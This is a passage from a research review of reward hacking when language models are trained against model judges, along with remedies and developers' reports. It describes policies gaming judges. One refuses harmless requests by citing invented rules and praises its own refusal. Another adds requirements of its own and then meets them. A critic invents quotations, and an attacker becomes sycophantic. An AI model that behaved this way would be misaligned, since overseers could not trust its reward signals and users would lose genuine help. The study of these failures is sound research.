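| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the limited number of comparisons, not how much the results would differ if training were repeated, because each row uses a single training run per judge.

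One run shows the familiar pattern of reward hacking. A policy with four billion parameters was trained for 460 steps on the verdicts of a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. By the end, the reference judge rated it slightly below a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge of the same size, which scored 542.

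Larger policies reached this turning point sooner. Under the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peaks at the end of training, whereas the four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion-parameter one around step 130. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on when the turning point came, but they measured this by KL divergence rather than training steps.

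Accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing among versions of the same judge. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps of its own training agreed with the reference judge 79.2% of the time, and the version saved after 300 steps agreed 82.3% of the time, but the earlier version trained a better policy. One possible reason is that a judge can get better at ranking human stories without getting better at ranking what a policy writes halfway through training. In Wang's mathematics experiments, by contrast, judges that started out more accurate tended to be harder to hack.

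The ranking of direct over reasoning judges depends heavily on the reference judge, which is a direct judge from the same model family. The small direct judges may simply share more of its preferences. Those preferences are also questionable, because in the runs where policy and judge both had four billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42, which is no better than chance.

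### Medical and scientific answers marked against rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used judges that hadn't learned from the reference. Their main policy, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered medical and scientific questions, and the judge marked each answer against a rubric for that question. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which marked the same answers against the same criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

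Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the last check. They then calculated how many of these new credits were wrong:

$$\text{wrong share} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5, the wrong share is 50%.

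| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the policy appeared to be learning was spurious. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine, so small policy size wasn't the cause.

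A criterion counts as newly credited each time the judge's verdict flips back to yes, and doubtful cases probably flip most often, which would inflate the share of new credits that were wrong. The medical policy trained with the weak judge still improved by the panel's marks, from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, before slipping to 0.36. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

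Some of the errors attributed to the strong judge may be the panel's. On criteria that medical and scientific experts had marked, gpt-oss-120b and the panel members matched the experts about equally well, with F1 scores of about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Counting only unanimous rejections makes mistakes by the panel less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### How the judges went wrong

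Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits into three types of about equal size. Suppose a criterion requires the answer to tell patients who develop a rash to stop taking a drug and call a doctor.

- **Partial credit for a compound requirement (36%).** The answer says to stop taking the drug but not to call a doctor, and the judge accepts it.
- **Reading in what isn't there (35%).** The answer never gives the instruction, but its cautious tone seems to imply it.
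- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The answer discusses the drug's side effects in general, and the judge treats this as close enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the near misses that the judge already accepted, much as the policies in Wang's experiments produced plausible but wrong arithmetic. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

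### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Marking every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when they removed the rubric. They call the result the self-internalization gap:

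$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid \text{question}) - \log \pi(y \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

The average is per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric in view and 0.4 without it, $\Delta$ is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without having it in view, $\Delta$ moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, $\Delta$ closely followed the panel's marks, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of theirs. The weak judges' scores kept rising until the end of the run or nearly so, so a developer could not have used them to decide when to stop.

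The method works because the policy could already follow a rubric in its prompt. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained policy's answers 0.75 when the prompt included the rubric, whereas answers written without it never scored above 0.38 at any point in training. Answers written with the rubric therefore provide a good and fairly stable target. But $\Delta$ only measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show when the rubric is a poor guide to quality.

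### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The panel of three models compared medical answers from the policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality, judged without rubrics (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
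|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

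A more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out, because it applies the same rubric, but it did reduce the damage. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. RubiCap's rubrics had a similar gap, yet people still preferred its trained captioner, which made one pass through the data, compared with five for the medical policy.

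The prompt for judging without rubrics probably exaggerated the models' preference for the untrained policy. It told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer without any, and the trained policy's main weakness is that it writes long answers with errors. Nobody asked physicians which answers they preferred. The link between presence criteria and long, error-prone answers is only a correlation. Retraining with more weight on errors would directly test whether the criteria cause such answers.

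### When the policy fools the reference judge too

Liu and colleagues also used the reference judge's scores as the measure of true quality, but their policies learned to exploit that judge. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a broad mix of instructions. The team used its scores to train Qwen3 judges, which they then used to train three policies, each with four to eight billion parameters.

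Policies trained against direct judges, which gave a score without reasoning, showed the usual pattern: their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell, while most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the fall and raised the peak but never prevented severe reward hacking by the end of training. A KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tested. Giving the largest direct judge a rubric for each instruction, written by the reference judge, didn't prevent it either.

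Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The policies' scores from the reference judge rose along with those from the training judge. They rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues found the reason when they inspected 100 outputs from the Llama policy, an eight-billion-parameter model that had trained against a reasoning judge half its size. In every output, the policy refused a harmless request by citing an invented rule, then added text, made to look separate from the answer, that confirmed the rule and praised the refusal. The reference judge accepted the rule as real and gave high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this trick.

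The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, although its answers were worthless to a user. It scored higher than far more capable systems, and among the models listed only OpenAI's o3 did better. On harder technical prompts, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It added requirements of its own to the user's request and then met them, so GPT-4.1 marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

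The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on the benchmark, so this outcome isn't inevitable. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same company, and the trick might not have worked on judges from other developers. But this experiment shows that the usual way of checking for hacking can fail completely. A fall in the reference score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, because the two judges' scores have diverged, but a rise in both scores can mean either that the outputs are better or that the policy has found a weakness the judges share.

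The same doubt applies to every rising curve in these experiments that only a model has checked. The doubt is smaller when the checker is a panel of models from several developers that had no part in training the judge, though nobody has tested Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on outputs like these. Having people read a sample of outputs is an easy safeguard, and here a glance at a few would have been enough.

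### Why the studies disagree about reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues found reasoning judges far better for training, but Raychev and colleagues usually found them worse. Both groups based this on their reference judges' scores, though their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How reasoning judges learned | Imitated the reference judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO on verdicts only |
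| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring | Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which answers directly |
| Task | Mixed instructions | Short stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, mostly on scores from 0 to 9 | DPO on pairs |
| Length of training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |

How the judges were trained probably matters most, because Liu and colleagues tested it separately. When they skipped the imitation and trained the judges with GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. The figures below measure agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect.

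| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose |

A likely explanation for the difference is that imitation taught the small judges to reason as the reference judge does, including its tendency to accept an invented rule. A policy that learned to exploit the small judge would then also be able to exploit the large one. Agreement on a fixed test doesn't explain the difference, because the two reasoning judges with four billion parameters were less than a point apart in agreement, and the direct judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of all. Judges trained on very short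 reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, also led to more severe hacking than those trained on about 200 tokens.

Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gives no reasoning, so they had none to copy. In both studies, the winning judges worked the same way as the reference judge, so each result may partly reflect that similarity rather than better judgement. Wu and colleagues' image judges avoid this problem, because people scored the results. Training one of those judges on a stronger model's written explanations raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6, even though the reward used only the probability of "yes". This suggests that learning from a stronger model's reasoning can make a better judge, at least for images.

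The length of training may also matter. The sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after step 700, but Raychev and colleagues compared their policies over only about 460 steps. Their direct judges might have led to a collapse if training had continued. In a separate set of runs, Raychev and colleagues weakened DPO's pull towards the starting policy fiftyfold, and the peak reference rating rose from 357 to 1,122, so those policies were still gaining from more optimisation.

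The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the high scores from the reference judge had different causes. Policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment earned them by deceiving that judge, while those in Raychev and colleagues' experiment earned them with stories that often shared an opening line and that another judge didn't clearly prefer. Neither study had people compare the outputs of policies trained with the two kinds of judge, so neither shows which kind leads to better writing.

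## Trials of remedies

Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before grading works only when there is a definite answer to match. Other remedies don't have that restriction, but researchers have mostly tested them on mathematics and chat, where they can use a known answer or a larger model to check whether the remedies worked.

### Penalising steep rewards instead of movement

A KL penalty holds back improvements along with exploits, and it failed to prevent hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise the steepness of the reward around the current policy instead. Their method, gradient regularisation, maximises

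$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the average score of a policy with weights $\phi$, and the gradient $\nabla J$ measures how fast that average would change if the weights changed slightly. The developer chooses $\gamma$. At the exact top of a peak the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak is, but training moves in noisy steps and keeps landing on the slopes. Around a sharp peak those slopes are steep, so the penalty steers the policy towards broad plateaus.

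To estimate the penalty's effect, the method calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, recalculates the gradient and uses the difference. It reuses the same sampled answers, so it adds little to the training time. In one mathematics experiment, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

Plateaus should be safer because true quality seldom changes abruptly between similar outputs. Suppose two captions differ only in a stray pair of brackets, but the judge scores one 3 points higher. If their true quality differs by at most half a point, the judge is wrong about at least one. Under the formula that turns score gaps into chances of winning, the judge's scores give the higher-scoring caption a 95% chance, when the true figure is at most 62%. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs,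 the larger the judge's error on its outputs must be.

A flat region doesn't imply that the judge is right, although a steep one implies that it is wrong. A judge that gives every long answer two extra points creates a wide plateau of overrated long answers, where a low gradient would be falsely reassuring. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could cause hacking on such a plateau. They didn't observe this and say they know of no such reward, but judges that favour length or accept fluent wrong working may be examples. The assumption about true quality also fits arithmetic badly, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

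The method was tested on grade-school mathematics with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the true answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Even though the judge had the answer, a policy trained without a penalty got undeserved scores by adding excess brackets and invented formatting tags.

| Training | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
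| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program checking answers, gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The team didn't tune the strength of either penalty in these runs, so a better KL setting might narrow the gap. On general instructions, where they tuned both, gradient regularisation still did better, but by a smaller margin. Its win rates against reference answers were 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% for three sizes of policy, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for the KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano generated the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged these comparisons.

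A small policy trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation also reached about the same accuracy as one trained with a four-billion-parameter judge and no regularisation. The runs took 84 and 88 minutes, so a developer can choose either method for about the same computation. But these judges compared an answer with an answer key, and the result may be different for a judge that has to find the errors in a caption by itself.

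A simpler variant keeps the KL penalty but periodically makes the current policy the new reference point. These resets raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the measure of true quality. Neither a weaker KL penalty nor one that shrank during training did as well. Within each cycle, the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the judge's error fell together, as the theory predicts. However, the resets require many more training steps and brought no gain for one of the four policies tested.

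### Several judges

In the first trials of multiple judges, the judges were near-copies of one another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a charge for disagreement,

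$$R = \text{mean}(r) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r)$$

Suppose four judges give a bad answer 2 points and a faulty fifth gives it 8, while all five give a plain answer 3. The bad answer wins if the reward is the average score, by 3.2 to 3. Using the lowest score instead puts the plain answer ahead, by 3 to 2. The third rule, with λ at 0.5, also puts the plain answer ahead, because the variance of 5.76 reduces the bad answer's reward to 3.2 − 0.5 × 5.76 = 0.32.

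The team used a reward model with seven billion parameters as the measure of true quality and flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. When the ensemble picked the best of many sampled answers, the two cautious rules prevented any decline in quality, but averaging did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

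Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model share its mistakes, so they pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with five separately pretrained reward models, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with one. Pretraining five models is expensive for a gain of that size.

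Even the separately pretrained judges shared faults. When their average score was the reward, the share of an assistant's answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the judges rewarded quality, and left out numbers when the judges rewarded factual consistency. The judges extrapolated from the same data in the same way, so they agreed when they were wrong, and disagreement between them did not reveal unfamiliar outputs as it is supposed to.

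*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that a larger ensemble averages away independent errors, but if the judges share a bias, training converges on the policy that is best for the biased average. This matches the limits of voting described earlier. It also suggests caution about the design in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which saves compute by putting three scoring layers on one shared model. This performed about as well as three separate reward models, but the scoring layers have even more in common than separate models do.

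Judges from different developers should be more varied. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) first had a four-billion-parameter policy judge its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability of the policy answering "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. In much longer runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

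They then averaged this reward with those of three other judges, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. This happened even though the rewards were averaged as logs, so a low probability from one judge sharply reduces the result. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The policy nevertheless found stock phrasing that most of the judges accepted.

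Giving the judge a few correct answers helped far more than adding three judges. With correct answers for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This is surprising, because a trick would still work on the other 99%. One possible explanation is again that the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". A trick that raises this probability from 90% to 99% gains about 0.1 points. If a judge with the correct answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01%, the trick loses about 9.2 points, which roughly cancels the gain on 99 other problems. A developer could try giving the judge careful human descriptions of 1% of the photographs, but a score out of ten couldn't penalise a rare failure so heavily.

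### An opposing critic

In the mathematics experiment described earlier, where a policy learned to exploit the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Kenton and colleagues also tried giving the judge an assistant with a reason to find mistakes. The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge's weights stayed fixed. Each round of debate had four steps:

1. The policy, in a role called Alice, writes a solution.
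2. The same policy, in a role called Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Training in both roles updates the same weights. After training, the developer uses only Alice's solutions, so the debate adds no computation in deployment. The hope is that rewarding an opponent for exposing false steps will keep Alice from earning reward with ones the judge would have missed.

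| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge alone and the true answers, or 45% of the gap. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak with the judge alone, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The comparison pools three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and there was only one run with the true answers.

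Debate was more useful after accuracy peaked, because accuracy then levelled off instead of declining. Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It fell steadily when the judge worked alone but remained stable for much longer with a critic. The lone judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, while the judge with a critic kept checking the solution step by step.

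The critic mattered more when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. One critique slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal from Alice raised accuracy almost to the level that the ordinary judge reached with one critique.

Bob exploited the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques kept getting longer, he won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but risked leaving too little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob mixed genuine objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. Instructing him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he was rewarded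 only for winning.

In a separate test, the team used the true answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Bob improved only slowly at this, but learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for that directly. The policy could therefore often identify wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. This difficulty may limit how much any critic can help.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Simpler alternatives to debate did not help. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to assess one, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the policy worked no better than no critic.

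Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate raised the accuracy of solutions but the hacking got worse. The critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy can still rise if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if it accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still earn above-average rewards. The difference in results may come from the task. The policy used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its easier problems, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement.

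Kenton and colleagues tested a judge weaker than the policy, whereas in captioning the judge is usually stronger, so their result applies to a stronger judge only by inference. One reason to make that inference is their hypothesis that strong enough optimisation will exploit any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", unless something counteracts it. However, a critic that shares the policy's weights may have little to tell a judge that knows more. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, studied debate without training and found that it helped only judges above a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues add that, for debate to help in that work, the critic also had to be better than the judge at telling right from wrong. A weaker critic might still help by directing the judge's attention. For example, a strong judge that overlooked the imaginary cat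 in a caption would probably notice the mistake if a critic told it to look at the chair.

### Updating the judge during training

A fixed judge goes out of date as the policy changes, and changing the judge's weights as well isn't enough by itself to remedy this. Rentschler and Roberts compared a frozen judge with one that shared the policy's current weights and found little difference in accuracy, presumably because the second judge got no feedback on its errors during training.

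*Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and a reward model together and reports that this counters reward hacking. However, its reward model compares answers with a reference answer, and its updates depend on outside language models.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested an approach that needs no reference answers. They leave the reward model alone and add a list of penalties that grows during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs, with their scores and a note of which ones training is about to reinforce. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A smaller model then checks every output against the current list, giving the reward

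$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A reply that scores 1.4 but shows two of the listed habits ends up with 0.4, below a plain reply that scores 0.9. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it. The large model runs in the background, so the main overhead is one extra check per reply.

The trials covered short stories and replies to counselling patients, with 200 training steps each. They used an outside benchmark to estimate true quality.

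| Training | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In the runs without penalties, which used the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The "Okay" opening also spread in the penalised counselling run until a penalty covered it. By the end of the unpenalised counselling run, the average reply showed more than four of the 20 habits the system had identified, compared with fewer than two in the penalised run.

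In counselling, the penalties improved communication quality more than clinical accuracy. The penalised policy's average late in training was 0.37 points higher on the first measure and 0.07 points higher on the second than that of the best version trained on the reward model alone. This may be because a model reading 32 outputs side by side can easily spot a repeated opening, but is less likely to spot errors that differ from one answer to the next, like the fluent arithmetic mistakes in Wang's experiments.

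Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. This did not prevent hacking, evidently because the policy could still find other exploits. Adding evolving penalties to the retrained model gave better results than retraining alone.

The search for exploits can also come before the real training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to attack a frozen reward model and a second model, the auditor, to recognise the attacks from the reward model's internal activity. An auditor trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on others. The exploits also transferred between tasks. An attacker trained to cheat on coding tasks became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for sycophancy.

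### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can stop near the peak, but needs something other than the judge to locate it. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when validation accuracy peaks avoids the collapse but leaves the judge just as vulnerable. Their accuracy figures came from an answer key. Kenton and colleagues argue that without one, a developer can't identify the best stopping point. Experience from an earlier run may not help either, because hacking set in sooner when they trained on a fifth of the problems. The self-internalization gap described earlier is one possible signal, but it requires a rubric.

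People could supply the missing measure by checking outputs at intervals. If an exploit appears in 10% of outputs, a sample of 30 will contain at least one example 96% of the time. The reader has to look at the outputs together, since a single reply that begins with "Okay" looks harmless. A sample this small can't show where accuracy peaked if the decline afterwards is gradual. To distinguish an accuracy of 72.6% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, people would have to grade about 2,400 separate answers from each version of the policy.

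## What developers report from training their own models

Companies that train large language models also use model judgements as reward, and a few have described the results. Their models are far larger than those in most of the experiments above, and some reached hundreds of millions of users. But the accounts rarely include a comparison run, so the cause of a problem is often uncertain.

### DeepSeek-R1: a few hundred steps of preference reward

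*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to reason at length before answering. For mathematics, programming and logic, the reward came from programs that checked the answers. The team decided against learned judges for these tasks because it had seen models exploit such judges in large-scale training, and because retraining a judge to keep up would have taken a lot of computation.

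For writing and general advice, the team trained two reward models. They trained the one for helpfulness on pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs in which the two answers' average scores differed by more than one point. They also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

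The judge was no larger than the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 come from the same base model, and the reward model had R1's architecture plus an output for the score. The reward model scored only the final answer, so that its scores would interfere less with the reasoning. The second reward model, for safety, learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and scored both the reasoning and the final answer.

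Despite these precautions, the team observed reward hacking with the helpfulness model. They show a training curve in which the reward rises while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. To limit this, they used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

The curve tracks programming performance, which measures helpfulness only indirectly. The reward model learned from questions that didn't involve reasoning, so a fall in the curve shows damage to a different ability. The model could be exploiting the judge's errors, or training on one goal could have weakened its performance on another. Plotting human ratings of the same answers would distinguish these explanations.

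The released model showed no such damage. The table compares it with the version before the last stage.

| Benchmark | How it is scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo compares answers | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo compares answers | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | Tests | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | Known answers | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Known answers | 66.9 | 63.7 |

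Programming improved, probably because the same stage also rewarded correct programs. The gains on the two benchmarks with a model judge are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it produced the preference data, so the reward and the benchmark were based on much the same kind of judgement, which may explain some of the gain.

### Kimi K2: a model that grades itself

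Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its model Kimi K2 (2025) judge its own answers to open-ended requests. Moonshot first trained K2 to compare answers, using existing preference data. K2 then wrote several answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs using a set of rubrics. Some rubrics described general virtues, such as clarity and natural conversation, and staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Two more rubrics, aimed at reward hacking, prohibited answers from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why they were good. The second rule would have penalised the captioning models in the RubiCap experiments that praised their own descriptions.

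A judge that is also the policy is no stronger than the policy, so Moonshot relied on keeping the judge up to date. During reinforcement learning, K2 also worked on problems with checkable answers, and Moonshot kept training the judge on K2's latest attempts at them. This gave the judge feedback on its mistakes, which was missing when Rentschler and Roberts let a judge share the policy's current weights. The feedback comes from tasks such as mathematics and programming, but Moonshot argues that it also improves K2's judgement of subjective work. Testing that would take a second run without the updates.

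Moonshot warns that K2 may sound more certain than it should when a question is ambiguous, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging and favour a single clear answer. In July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. Human votes are better evidence than another model's verdict, but the ranking reflects everything that went into K2, not just the rubrics, and voters may also favour confident answers.

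Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a much wider use of model judges. They score the work of coding and search agents as well as chat replies, usually in addition to a verifiable reward. This helps when every attempt at a programming task passes the tests, because a judge can still prefer the clearest answer. The judges assess qualities such as relevance, level of detail and the appearance of an agent's output. To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks, so that the policy isn't trained on a single set of preferences.

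For visual puzzles, the older Kimi K2 checks the new model's answers. Kimi K2 is weaker than the new model and is a text model, so it presumably compares each answer with a known solution instead of examining the picture. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, even a very small judge made such comparisons reliably.

### Deliberative alignment: a judge with the rules in view

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach reasoning models the text of human-written safety rules, so that they think about the relevant rules before answering. OpenAI used it for its o-series models. The stages, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also sets out, are as follows:

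1. A reasoning model receives prompts together with the safety rules, and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge filters out poor examples.
3. The policy learns to imitate the remaining examples, without the rules in its prompt.
4. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers and a judge scores them.

*Deliberative alignment*, an explanation from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes a last stage of training in which the judge compares each answer with the written rules, while the model being trained has to answer from memory. The judge's advantage is that it can see the rules, so it needn't be a larger model. Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap measures progress in a similar situation.

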